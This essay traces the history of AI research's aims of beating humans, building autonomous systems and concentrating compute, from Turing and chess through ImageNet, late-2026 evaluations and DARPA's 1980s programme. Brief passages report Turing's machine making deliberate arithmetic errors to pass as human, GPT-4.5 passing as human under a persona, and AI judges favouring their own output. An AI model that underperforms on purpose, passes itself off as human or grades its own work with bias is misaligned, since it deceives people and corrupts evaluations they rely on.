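# Competition with humans, autonomy and concentrated compute in the history of AI research

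## What is meant by competition, autonomy and concentrated compute in AI research?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines to do things that people need intelligence to do, such as playing chess, translating a letter or proving a theorem. Many AI researchers have wanted machines that do these things better than people and without a person's help. Almost from the beginning, others have wanted machines that help people do them. The most capable AI systems now come from a few companies that can afford enormous amounts of computing power, and some critics think the ambition to build machines that outperform people and work without them is part of the reason.

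Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021), in *How AI Fails Us*, a Harvard discussion paper of December 2021, turned that suspicion into a thesis. The seven authors include the economist Daron Acemoglu, the political theorist Danielle Allen and the machine-learning researcher Michael Jordan. Some of them worked for Microsoft, which funded the AI company OpenAI. They held that the leading AI programmes share three commitments:

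- Human competition: researchers define intelligence by comparison with people, and aim to surpass them.
- Autonomy: researchers want a machine that is independent of human input and oversight, and they count that independence as success.
- Centralisation: money and decisions gather in the hands of a small group of engineers.

The paper called this package "actually existing AI", after the phrase "actually existing socialism", because it criticised what the big laboratories did and hoped for, not an ideal of AI. It objected to the direction of research, meaning the problems a field chooses to work on, and not to the techniques, many of which it accepted as useful.

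### The evidence from mission statements

The authors drew the commitments from three short statements by the organisations they considered dominant: OpenAI, DeepMind (a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company) and Facebook AI Research.

| Laboratory | Statement | Competition with humans | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | Explicit | Explicit |
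| DeepMind | "Solve intelligence, then use that to solve everything else" | Inferred by the authors | Inferred by the authors |
| Facebook AI Research | "Human-level AI" | Explicit | Taken from the founder's other work |

The definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in OpenAI's Charter fits best. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* reported on the Charter in April 2018. AGI usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. OpenAI's definition is narrower because it is based on economically valuable work, and it also requires the system to be highly autonomous.

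DeepMind's statement fits less well, as the authors acknowledged. They called it "more oblique" and inferred competition with humans from it, reasoning that if intelligence is a single thing that can be solved, and people have it, then outdoing people must be at least part of solving it. They also granted that, in practice, DeepMind had often avoided a single-minded focus on comparison with humans. On autonomy, they took the statement to mean that the finished intelligence would solve everything else by itself.

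Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, has given a different account of that second half. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published, he said that "solve intelligence" had meant building AGI, which supports the paper's reading. But he said "everything else" had meant the big questions of science, and he spoke of building tools to help the best scientists answer them faster. That is closer to augmentation, which means designing technology so that people can do more while still doing or directing the work. Hassabis was looking back over sixteen years, after winning a Nobel Prize for a scientific tool, so his account doesn't settle what he meant in 2010.

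The Facebook statement is the least detailed of the three. Yann LeCun founded the laboratory in 2013, and The Next Web's *How Facebook’s Yann LeCun is charting a path to human-level artificial intelligence* (2020) described his aim in much the same words. The phrase uses humans as the standard but doesn't specify whether the machine should work alone. Siddarth and colleagues admitted that autonomy was "least visible" here and relied on LeCun's frequent use of the term "autonomous AI" elsewhere.

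Concentration appears in none of the three statements. The paper instead cites a longer 2021 essay by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It could also have cited Hassabis. IBTimes UK reported that he once described DeepMind as "a kind of Apollo Programme mission for AI", with over 100 research scientists in one place.

This evidence has a more general weakness. A mission statement records what a founder wanted the public to hear, and the same laboratories built things that fit it poorly. Siddarth and colleagues listed several. They counted DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as a departure from competition with humans because people were never good at that task, and Copilot, a programming assistant, as a departure from autonomy. They also counted AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, as a departure because its intelligence is unrelated to the human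 kind. That is odd, because Google DeepMind presents AlphaGo as the first program to defeat a Go world champion. The two descriptions are compatible only if competition with humans has two parts: copying how people think, and using people as the opponent to beat. AlphaGo played moves that no human had thought of, but its makers still tested it against a human champion. In what follows, competition with humans means the second part, setting human performance as the target or yardstick.

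OpenAI has also loosened its definition of AGI since 2018. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", without mentioning autonomy or work. Altman's *Our principles* (2026) kept the mission but did not define AGI, and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) summed up the change as less AGI and more about power. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). DeepMind has also softened its public mission, which Google DeepMind's *Finding humour in AI* gives as building AI "responsibly to benefit humanity", though Hassabis told his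 Stanford audience that the company might go back to the old one.

The aims seem to have changed less than the words. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, of September 2026, gives as its first goal "building an automated AI researcher", together with ways for people to remain part of the process. OpenAI also still compares AI with people, but for a different purpose. In 2018 it treated human performance as a mark to pass. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, of 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) may become relative to people. They did not say where the first limit should lie, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

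### Two aims and a consequence

The authors treat human competition and autonomy as aims, and centralisation as "a practical consequence of the agenda rather than an a priori goal". They argue that if people judge an AI system by the intelligence it shows on its own, help from people outside the system counts against it, while money and machinery put inside it do not. A laboratory that wants the clearest claim to success will therefore put in as many resources and involve as few people as it can, which leaves a small group in charge of a great deal of capital.

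Their main illustration is GPT-3, OpenAI's text-generating program. By their account, Microsoft invested $1 billion in its development through OpenAI in a single year, when OpenAI had about 150 employees. They inferred that this must be one of the largest sums ever directed by so small a group. They estimated that the Soviet Union in 1975 had roughly the same ratio of investment to state planning agency employees. The example shows how concentrated the investment was, but not whether the wish for autonomy caused that concentration or large models were simply expensive.

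The paper also states the link with varying strength. Its abstract describes the dominant vision as "tending to concentrate power", while its introduction says that applying the vision "necessarily implies centralizing decision-making authority". Its conclusion lists centralisation among the "guiding goals" to be replaced with more cooperative ones, although the paper earlier denies that centralisation is a goal. Showing a tendency, a necessity or a goal requires different evidence. The fairest version to test is the one in the paper's definition, which says that aiming for competition with humans and for autonomy pushes towards concentration.

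### Some technical terms

In symbolic AI, programmers write explicit facts and rules, and the machine reaches conclusions by applying them and searching through the possibilities. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked in a related way. Hassabis describes it as hand-chosen rules of thumb combined with brute-force search.

A neural network is a large web of simple calculating units rather than a list of rules. The strength of each connection between units is a number. Training adjusts these numbers, usually by running the network on many examples and changing the numbers slightly each time to reduce its errors. The trained network is often called a model.

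Compute is the computing power that a laboratory uses to train or run an AI system. Researchers measure training compute by the number of arithmetic operations. Scaling means improving AI systems mainly by using more compute, more data and larger models. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model, on more than 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that do most of the calculation in modern AI.

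A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare AI systems. Many benchmarks include a human baseline, which is the score or time of particular people on the same tasks. The claim that a system has reached "human level" on a benchmark means that it did at least as well as those people on those tasks.

### Words with more than one meaning

All three of the thesis's key words have other uses in writing about AI, and some apparent disagreements come from this.

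"Competition" has two meanings in writing about AI. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's strategy and communications director, was describing competition with humans when he told the US Congress in 2018 about systems "capable of out-competing human champions" at the video game Dota 2. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a catalogue of the dangers that researchers have attributed to AI, uses "competitive dynamics" to mean developers or states racing one another and releasing unsafe systems as a result. OpenAI's Charter contains both ideas, since the company there defined AGI by outperforming humans and also worried about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". Altman and Brockman wrote in November 2026 that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". This does not contradict what Siddarth and colleagues claimed about competition, because they meant machines measured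 against people, while Altman and Brockman meant rivalry between firms.

Autonomy here means a system's ability to carry out a task without human direction or supervision while it runs. People often confuse this with learning without human examples. Deep Blue got its chess knowledge from people, but nobody chose its moves during a game. DQN, an early DeepMind program, learned 49 Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and an instruction to maximise the score, so it needed neither human examples to learn nor human help to play. AlphaFold, by contrast, learned from about 150,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over some fifty years, and biologists use its predictions as one step in their own research.

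The word "unsupervised" adds to the confusion about autonomy. Siddarth and colleagues called GPT-3 a "large-scale unsupervised language model". In machine learning, the term means that nobody labelled the training examples with the right answers, not that nobody watches the model at work. People also wrote most of the text that GPT-3 learned from. GPT-6 Astra is much closer to being autonomous because OpenAI designed it to act directly inside other software, whereas an older assistant would have recommended what a person should do next.

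Some writers also speak of human autonomy, which could well decrease as machines become more autonomous. *The AI risk repository* lists "loss of human agency and autonomy" as a danger of handing key decisions to machines, and Altman promised in *Our principles* to give users "the autonomy they need".

Compute, data and decisions can each be concentrated, but they are not always concentrated together. With AlphaFold, one company held the compute and employed the engineers, while the training data came from a public database. DeepMind gave away its predictions for some 200 million proteins, but Hassabis and Google's executives made that decision and could have decided otherwise. Altman relied on the same distinction in *Our principles*, where he defended "buying huge amounts of compute" and also asked that AI laboratories not make the key decisions about AI alone. His position makes sense only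 if a company can hold the compute without also controlling the decisions, which the Harvard authors would doubt. They define centralisation in terms of both capital and decision-making, so counting who owns the chips would measure only part of it.

### Four periods

The dates below mark when each approach became prominent. None disappeared when the next one arrived, and neural networks are about as old as the field.

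- From the 1950s, symbolic AI. The computer scientist John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955, in a proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. For three decades most of the field's prestige went to programs that reasoned with explicit rules.
- From the late 1980s, measured tasks. Funders and researchers increasingly judged systems by their scores on shared tests, first in areas such as speech recognition. Statistical methods that learned from data did well on these tests and gradually displaced hand-written rules.
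- From 2012, deep learning, which means training neural networks with many layers. LeCun and a few others had kept faith in such networks through an "AI winter" of low funding. In 2012 one of them won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and large technology companies began to hire the people who knew how to build them. The laboratories in the Harvard paper are products of these years: DeepMind dates from 2010, Facebook AI Research from 2013 and OpenAI from 2015. Their mission statements are therefore no evidence about what AI researchers wanted in the half-century before.
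- Since about 2020, general-purpose models and agents. Researchers at Google had introduced the transformer, a design for neural networks that suits very large models, in 2017. GPT-3 followed in 2020 and could do many different language tasks after a single course of training. Companies have since turned such models into agents, which use software and carry out long tasks with little or no human direction.

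## How did matching and beating humans become the measure of progress?

AI researchers were comparing machines with people in the field's first decade, long before the AI laboratories of the 2010s. These early comparisons took several forms, only one of which was a contest that a machine could win.

### The founding texts

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss, with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would make mistakes as often as before. The man's success in this game, now called the Turing test, was therefore an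 early human baseline. Turing expected that in about fifty years a computer could play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes.

Turing also raised an objection to his own test. A man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic. Similarly, a machine might fail to pass as a man even though it did something that deserves to be called thinking, because its thinking was very different from a person's. Turing called this objection "a very strong one" and answered only that it would not matter if a machine did play the game well. A failure would therefore prove little, although a pass would count in the machine's favour. Imitating a person could also require a machine to perform worse than it was able to. In one of Turing's sample answers, the player is asked to add 34957 to 70764,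 pauses for about thirty seconds and replies 105621, which is wrong by a hundred. Turing explained later in the paper that a machine built for the game would make such mistakes on purpose.

Language models have since passed the Turing test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), participants held five-minute conversations with a person and a program at the same time. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a human persona, participants picked it as the human 73% of the time.

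The imitation game measures how closely a machine resembles a human, but Turing ended his paper with the broader hope that machines would "compete with men in all purely intellectual fields". He suggested starting with either chess or teaching a machine with good sense organs to speak English, and thought researchers should try both.

McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed the 1956 Dartmouth workshop in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, which used human abilities only to define the field's scope. They conjectured that a machine could simulate any feature of intelligence that could be described precisely enough. They wanted machines to "solve kinds of problems now reserved for humans", but they set no target score and named no opponent. Their seven topics include language, abstraction, self-improvement and networks of artificial neurons,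 but no games. They also thought that the main obstacle was a shortage of good programs rather than machine capacity, but in computer chess the main obstacle turned out to be capacity.

The contest with humans began in November 1957, when Herbert Simon spoke to a meeting of operations researchers in Pittsburgh. His address, written with Allen Newell, was published as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes its four forecasts for the next ten years. A computer would become the world's chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. Only the chess forecast had a built-in way to score success.

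Simon and Newell were less interested in chess than in getting computers to handle the problems executives face, where the goal is vague and the important facts are often not numbers. They expected heuristics, the kind of rules of thumb people use, to make that possible. Chess took forty years instead of the ten they had forecast. But in the emails that make up Rapaport and Simon (1998), *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, Simon called the forecasts "a highly successful exercise in futurology", said they had nothing to do with the Turing test, and added that he would make them again.

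### Why chess became the standard experiment

By the 1970s researchers were calling chess the "drosophila" of AI, after the fruit fly on which geneticists did much of their early work. In *Chess as the Drosophila of AI*, McCarthy (1990) credited the phrase to the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod. As McCarthy remembered it, Kronrod may have been defending himself against physicists who complained about the computer time he used for a chess match.

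Researchers usually gave technical reasons for choosing chess. Claude Shannon, who wrote the first article on programming a computer to play chess, said in 1950 that the game's moves and goal were sharply defined and that it was neither trivial nor hopelessly hard. The historian Nathan Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, points out that other games, such as checkers and Go, had these virtues too. He attributes the choice to what chess players had already developed. Their standard notation gave programmers a large stock of recorded games that were easy to enter into a computer. Their numerical ratings could be used to measure a program's progress. Their tournaments had settled rules and an audience. Chess also had prestige, at least in the West, and Simon wrote in 1973 that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the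 core of human intellectual endeavor".

Most chess programs came to rely on minimax. The program lists its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on to a fixed depth. It then scores each final position, for example by counting one point for a pawn, three for a knight or bishop, five for a rook and nine for a queen. Finally, it works backwards, assuming that each side will choose what is best for itself. Suppose the program is playing White and deciding whether to advance the king's pawn or the queen's pawn. Black's replies to the king's pawn lead to positions that score +3 or −2 for White, and the replies to the queen's pawn lead to +1 or 0. Black would choose −2 after the king's pawn and 0 after the queen's pawn, so the program advances the queen's pawn, even though +3 was the highest score available.

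Only the scoring step needs much knowledge of chess. The rest is calculation, so a faster computer can look further ahead with the same program. Shannon had preferred a selective method that would examine only promising moves, as people do. But minimax was robust and easy to program, and it improved with every generation of hardware. After a minimax program won the first American computer chess championships in the early 1970s, researchers almost completely abandoned the selective approach.

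Ensmenger argues that this success narrowed the field. Simon and Newell had wanted a chess program to make good moves for the right reasons, so that it would help explain human thought. Research suggested that human players rarely look more than a move or two ahead and depend on recognising patterns. Minimax gave no insight into how they do this and was of little use for most other problems. Researchers in language or deductive reasoning had no comparable victories, which mattered in the 1970s, when the critical Lighthill Report in Britain led governments to cut AI funding.

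Public contests drew more attention to beating people. After the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus mocked the chess programs of the 1960s, AI researchers arranged for him to play one, and he lost. The researchers used the result against him, although his arguments about the limits of AI did not depend on how well he played. From 1980 the Fredkin Prize offered $100,000 for the first program to beat a reigning world champion.

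It is less clear how far chess steered AI as a whole. The Computer History Museum's history of games in AI also describes chess as a hardware problem by the 1980s, but describes the rest of the field as moving in the opposite direction, towards "expert systems" that held large stores of specialist knowledge. It describes chess programs as largely irrelevant to AI by 1997. If so, Ensmenger's case is strongest for the 1970s, and chess can't explain much about the direction of research afterwards.

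### From Deep Thought to AlphaGo

| Year | Contest | Result | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Deep Thought against a chess grandmaster | First computer win over a grandmaster in a tournament | Purpose-built search machine |
| 1996 | Deep Blue against Garry Kasparov | Kasparov won 4–2 | 256 custom chips, about 100 million positions a second |
| 1997 | Deep Blue against Kasparov | Deep Blue won 3½–2½ | 480 custom chips, about 200 million positions a second |
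| 2016 | AlphaGo against Lee Sedol at Go | AlphaGo won 4–1 | 48 of Google's specialised AI chips |

Deep Thought began at Carnegie Mellon University and later became IBM's Deep Blue. Its designer, Feng-hsiung Hsu, wrote in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999) that solving the "computer chess problem" involved beating the human world champion in a match at regulation speed. One of his original goals was to see what would happen if he made an existing type of chess machine a thousand times faster. *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov*, an article in the computer magazine Byte, reports that his machines had become 4,000 times faster since 1985.

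Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in May 1997 was narrow and rested on six games. IBM spent millions of dollars on the machine and dismantled it straight afterwards, and researchers never got a full account of how it worked. McCarthy complained in *Science* that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies for racing. They would have learned something, he wrote, but mainly they would have "very fast fruit flies". Deep Blue's own engineers did not claim it was intelligent, and said that if the building caught fire, Kasparov would run out and the machine would stay where it was.

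Chess also complicates the link between competition with humans and concentrated compute. Minimax programs ran on almost any computer. Microchess, a 1976 program, fitted into about a thousand bytes of memory, and its versions for home computers sold more than 50,000 copies. Thousands of amateurs wrote or modified their own programs. But beating the best player in the world required a company like IBM.

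This approach did not work for Go because the game has far too many possible moves. When Ensmenger was writing, the best Go programs played only as well as an advanced amateur. DeepMind's AlphaGo used neural networks that had learned from millions of moves by human experts and from games against itself. In *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, Hassabis (2016) described its match against Lee Sedol, whom he called the best player of the past decade. They played in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016 for a prize of $1 million, and AlphaGo won four games to one. It lost the fourth game after answering Lee's brilliant 78th move with a mistake.

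DeepMind's researchers later reported that the version of AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol ran on 48 tensor processing units, chips that Google designed for neural networks, in a passage quoted in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017). Business Insider's *Here's how much computing power Google DeepMind needed to beat Lee Sedol* gave 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 GPUs, but those figures came from a DeepMind paper about an earlier version, published two months before the match. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, used four tensor processing units to beat the version that played Lee.

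AlphaGo weakens the case against making it a goal to beat human champions. Its developers had the same goal as Deep Blue's, but Go was a different kind of problem, and winning required methods that proved useful well beyond games. Much of what Ensmenger and McCarthy disliked seems to have come from pursuing that goal in chess, where speed was enough to win.

### The human baseline in ImageNet

A match tests a machine against an opponent who is trying to win, while a benchmark can rank programs without comparing them to humans. The shared tests that speech-recognition groups adopted in the 1980s, with money from the US defence agency DARPA, ranked programs only against each other. When a benchmark includes a human baseline, its results also become a claim about how programs compare with people.

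ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million labelled photographs, is the best-known example. From 2010 its makers ran a yearly contest in which programs sorted some of the photographs into 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses per photograph, and its "top-5 error" was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning error rates as 28.2% in 2010, 16.4% in 2012, 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017. It adds that a trained human has an error rate of about 5%, and that the 2015 winner, ResNet, was the first to beat this.

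The 5% comes from one annotator, called A1 in the contest organisers' own paper, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). A1 practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500, with an error of 5.1%. A second annotator, A2, practised on 100 images and then got 31 of 258 wrong, or 12%. Both used an interface written by the researcher Andrej Karpathy. According to his web page, the best annotators reached about 5.1% only "after a lot of training".

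In February 2015 a Microsoft team reported an error of 4.94%. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, their paper, described this as the first published result to surpass humans on the challenge. The textbook instead credits ResNet, which came some months later. A Google team soon reported 4.8%. Concluding from these results that "computers see better than humans" takes four steps, and each has a problem.

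1. *From a lower score to better than A1.* The gap between 4.94% and 5.1% is 0.16 percentage points, or two or three images in 1,500. Chance alone could have moved A1's score by about 1.1 points in either direction on a sample of that size. The Microsoft result was a tie.
2. *From A1 to people.* GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, got about 6.8% of A1's images wrong, so A1 beat it. On A2's images GoogLeNet missed 15 and A2 missed 31. Machines had therefore already overtaken "humans" in 2014 if A2 was the human. The organisers also tried counting an image as correct if either annotator got it right. On the 204 images that both had labelled, this "optimistic" human had an error of 2.4%, against 4.9% for GoogLeNet.
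3. *From the score to seeing.* The annotators' mistakes came mostly from two sources. They could not tell similar categories apart, and the categories included 120 kinds of dog. Or they did not realise that the right category was on the list. Someone who calls a dog a dog, without knowing its breed, has no trouble with their eyesight. The Microsoft team said plainly that their result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general.
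4. *From these photographs to others.* Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. The accuracy of the programs fell by 11 to 14%.

Five years after the headlines, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) published a better comparison, *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, which took a year and used five trained labellers. They first had people record every label that fitted each of 40,000 images, because many photographs show more than one thing. Only the newest programs of 2020 matched the best of the five labellers. On the 590 categories of objects, where knowledge of dog breeds doesn't help, human accuracy was still 4% higher than the best program's on the original images and 10% higher on a new test set. The people did equally well on both sets of images,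 while every program did worse on the new one.

Flaws in the labels understated how accurate the programs were and overstated their recent progress. According to *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024), nearly half of the errors that remained for good programs were acceptable alternative answers, though about 40% were mistakes that a human reviewer could easily spot. *Are we done with ImageNet?* collected new labels and found that recent progress was substantially smaller than the original labels suggested. The progress was still real, since the winning error rate fell more than tenfold in seven years. But there was little evidence for the comparison with people, which a 2026 textbook still repeats.

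### Objections to the yardstick, and a defence

Raji, Bender and colleagues, in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), object to using any single benchmark as a measure of general ability. The title comes from a children's book in which a Muppet visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world but contains an odd assortment of rooms. They compare ImageNet and the language benchmark GLUE to that museum. They argue that a test of general vision or general understanding would need tasks chosen by some theory of what those abilities consist of, but that the makers of these benchmarks mostly used what was easy to collect.

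This is a question of construct validity, which means whether a test measures what it claims to measure. It was less of a worry for the older shared tests, because someone who wants a machine to transcribe speech can test it on transcribing speech. "Understanding language" has no such direct test, so a high score on GLUE does not establish what the program can do elsewhere. Raji and colleagues do not deny that benchmarks are useful, but they object to the claims people base on them, and "human-level vision" was a claim of this kind.

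The software engineer David Parnas argued in *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Communications of the ACM, 2017) that copying how people do a task is rarely the best way for a computer to do it, and can be dangerous. People can use rules of thumb safely because they usually notice when a rule suggests something stupid, whereas a computer keeps following it. In his example, a laboratory tried to build a robot to replace assistants who fetched tools from a box on an assembly line. The robot could not find the right tool in the heap, so the engineers had the workers hand each tool to the robot, which put it away and so knew where it was. "We don't need machines that simulate people", Parnas concluded. He wanted machines to do what people can't do, won't do or don't do well.

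Parnas wrote in his column that conventional programs generally outperform neural networks and that neural networks can do nothing new, which was already hard to maintain a year after AlphaGo and is harder to maintain now. His argument against imitation holds despite that mistake, but it does not apply to competition with humans in the sense used here, because Deep Blue played nothing like a person and Parnas regarded game-playing programs as harmless. He was objecting to something closer to the Turing test. He cited Eliza, Joseph Weizenbaum's program of the 1960s, which talked like a psychotherapist and fooled some users, although it had no information about the subjects it discussed.

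There are good reasons to use human performance as a target, many of them in Ensmenger's history. Outsiders can understand it, since a government official who cannot judge a search algorithm can still see who won a chess match. Claims are also easy to check. Everyone could see in 1967 that the chess forecast had failed, but people could have argued forever about whether most psychological theories now took the form of programs. When Deep Blue lost in public in 1996 and AlphaGo lost a game in 2016, neither IBM nor DeepMind could redefine the result.

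That defence works best for a match against a named opponent under agreed rules. It is much weaker for claims of "human level" performance on a benchmark, because outsiders seldom know who the human was. An official who read in 2015 that computers had overtaken people at recognising images would have understood the claim but come away with a false belief.

### What the tests of late 2026 compare

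As AI systems improved, researchers began comparing them with specialists rather than amateurs and volunteers, on tasks closer to paid work. The evaluation group METR measures the length of a task by the time skilled people need to complete it. Three tests show how much the results depend on what the machine's work is compared with.

| Test | Standard of comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Correct answers to very hard mathematics problems | 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
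| GDPval | A professional's finished work on the same task | Best system equal or better in just under half of cases, September 2025 |
| Epoch AI's own work | The standard Epoch expects of its employees | None of six systems met it on any task, November 2026 |

Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI. The best score was about 5% when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem still unsolved by AI. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best systems. This declaration did not depend on a comparison with human scores. The problems are so specialised that few mathematicians could attempt many of them, so an average human baseline would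 mean very little.

In September 2025 OpenAI published GDPval, a test built around something close to the company's own definition of AGI, which refers to economically valuable work. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations supplied tasks from their jobs along with their own finished work. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared that work with an AI system's, without knowing which was which. This fixes several of the faults in the ImageNet baseline, because GDPval uses many people, all of them experts doing their normal work. But each task comes with its instructions already written. The test leaves out finding out what the client wants and revising work the client dislikes, which together make up a large part of most jobs.

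Epoch AI also gave six recent systems tasks drawn from its staff's work and graded the results by hand (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026). None met the standard Epoch expects of employees on any task, although two of Anthropic's Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks the systems reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason for caution about using AI systems as judges in such comparisons.

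An employer's standard is demanding, since real employees sometimes fall short of it too, and this one comes from a single small organisation with unusual work. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of the benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the index that Epoch compiles from benchmark scores, but on Epoch's own work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher.

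## Why did AI programmes aim for machines that work without supervision?

GDPval and Epoch AI's test on its own work both give a machine a complete task to do alone. A machine could also outperform people under supervision, so working without supervision is a separate aim. Much of the history of that aim is military, because the defence agency DARPA was the main funder of early American AI.

In 1966, one of DARPA's long-term goals was to build automatons that could gather, process and transmit battlefield information, according to *DARPA's Impact on AI* (Brachman, Gunning and Burke, 2020). The nearer goal was a mobile robot that could do simple jobs by itself. The Stanford Research Institute worked on one, called Shakey, until 1972. Shakey moved around a few rooms and corridors, where it could switch lights on and off and push boxes. It turned a command in simple English into a plan of about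 six actions. For example, it could infer that it had to roll up a ramp before it could push a box off a platform. DARPA then lost interest in robot hardware for about twelve years.

### The reasons DARPA gave in 1983

DARPA's *Strategic Computing*, a plan dated 28 October 1983, explains at length why DARPA wanted autonomous machines. DARPA promised machines that would perform complex tasks "with little human intervention, or even with complete autonomy". It expected the programme to cost about $600 million over its first five years.

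One reason was that faster weapons with longer ranges had sped up battles, and the crews of aircraft, tanks and ships were receiving more information than they could act on in time. In the extreme case, defence against nuclear missiles, DARPA thought that commanders would have to rely almost completely on automated systems. To keep people out of danger, DARPA also imagined vehicles that would scout deep in enemy territory with nobody on board or steering from a distance. It complained too that military staffs had grown large and "labor-intensive", while computers had already replaced human operators in some routine surveillance and monitoring.

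DARPA also regarded a machine's need for help as a sign that it was not yet intelligent. Its example was a radar that tracked aircraft automatically. In a recent conflict, enemy aircraft had approached in groups of four and then split up in four directions. The radar jittered around the middle of the group until it had lost all four. Programmers in the home country had to write new software and fly it out to the radar sites, which took several days. Brachman and his co-authors, who describe DARPA's work from the inside, put the same view more theoretically. They expect an intelligent system to adapt to situations nobody foresaw, and they count chess programs as intelligent only in a limited sense because these programs can't adapt in this way.

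The radar story supports the case for autonomy less than it seems to. DARPA itself wrote that the solution was logically simple, but that the forces in the field had no way to put it into the machine. A radar that its operators could instruct would have solved the problem as well as one that needed no operators.

DARPA also reported that commanders were "particularly concerned about the role autonomous systems would play" as peace gave way to war, when the rules on using force can change quickly. Its example was missile defence, the situation in which it thought machines were most necessary. Some computer scientists protested publicly against the programme.

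The plan was also meant to win funding. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) describes a disagreement between Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, and Robert Cooper, the agency's director. Kahn wanted to build a broad base of technology and see what uses emerged. Cooper believed that Congress would pay only for specific military systems with target dates, and he prevailed. He also expected difficult applications to "pull" the research forward. Roland and Shiman remark that anyone who wants a billion new dollars from Congress has to promise a lot. Their history deserves some weight on this point because DARPA commissioned it, then withdrew its support before they had finished.

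### What the programme built

| Application | Intended user | What the machine would do | What people would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous land vehicle | Army | Plan a route of up to 50 km across country, drive it at up to 60 km/h, identify targets and report back | Set the destination and the mission |
| Pilot's associate | Air Force | Watch for faults, advise on tactics and take over routine chores | Fly the aircraft and make the main decisions |
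| Battle management | Navy | Forecast events, propose courses of action and write up the chosen plan | Choose the course of action |

Only the vehicle was supposed to work by itself. DARPA described the pilot's associate as "not replacing but complementing the pilot". On the same page where it promised complete autonomy, it also promised "capable associates" that would augment people's abilities. The largest American AI programme of the 1980s therefore pursued both autonomy and augmentation. The two overlapped, because a pilot could tell the associate in advance to take certain actions on its own, such as adjusting the controls if a wing was damaged.

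The aerospace company Martin Marietta built the Autonomous Land Vehicle, a large white box on eight wheels. Its software located the edges of the road in video camera images, calculated the centre and steered along it. In May 1985 it covered 1,016 metres of road in 1,060 seconds, or about 3.5 km/h. By November 1987 it averaged 14 km/h and could steer around plastic rubbish bins. That summer it had also driven across open country on a route it had chosen itself, but in trials over the following year it completed only about 75% of such drives.

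Detecting the road was much harder than anyone had expected. Shadows, patches of new asphalt and dirt from other vehicles confused the software, and in autumn the low sun glittered on pebbles in the road surface. The engineers had hoped to use one road-following program but needed several. They also had to give a demonstration every few months, so they wrote software to suit the demonstration track. One program for avoiding obstacles worked on the road but couldn't be tested in a car park. The day after the successful demonstration of November 1987, the vision researcher Takeo Kanade told a review panel that the project was "too much demo-driven". DARPA cancelled it in April 1988. The army, the vehicle's intended user, had never shown much interest.

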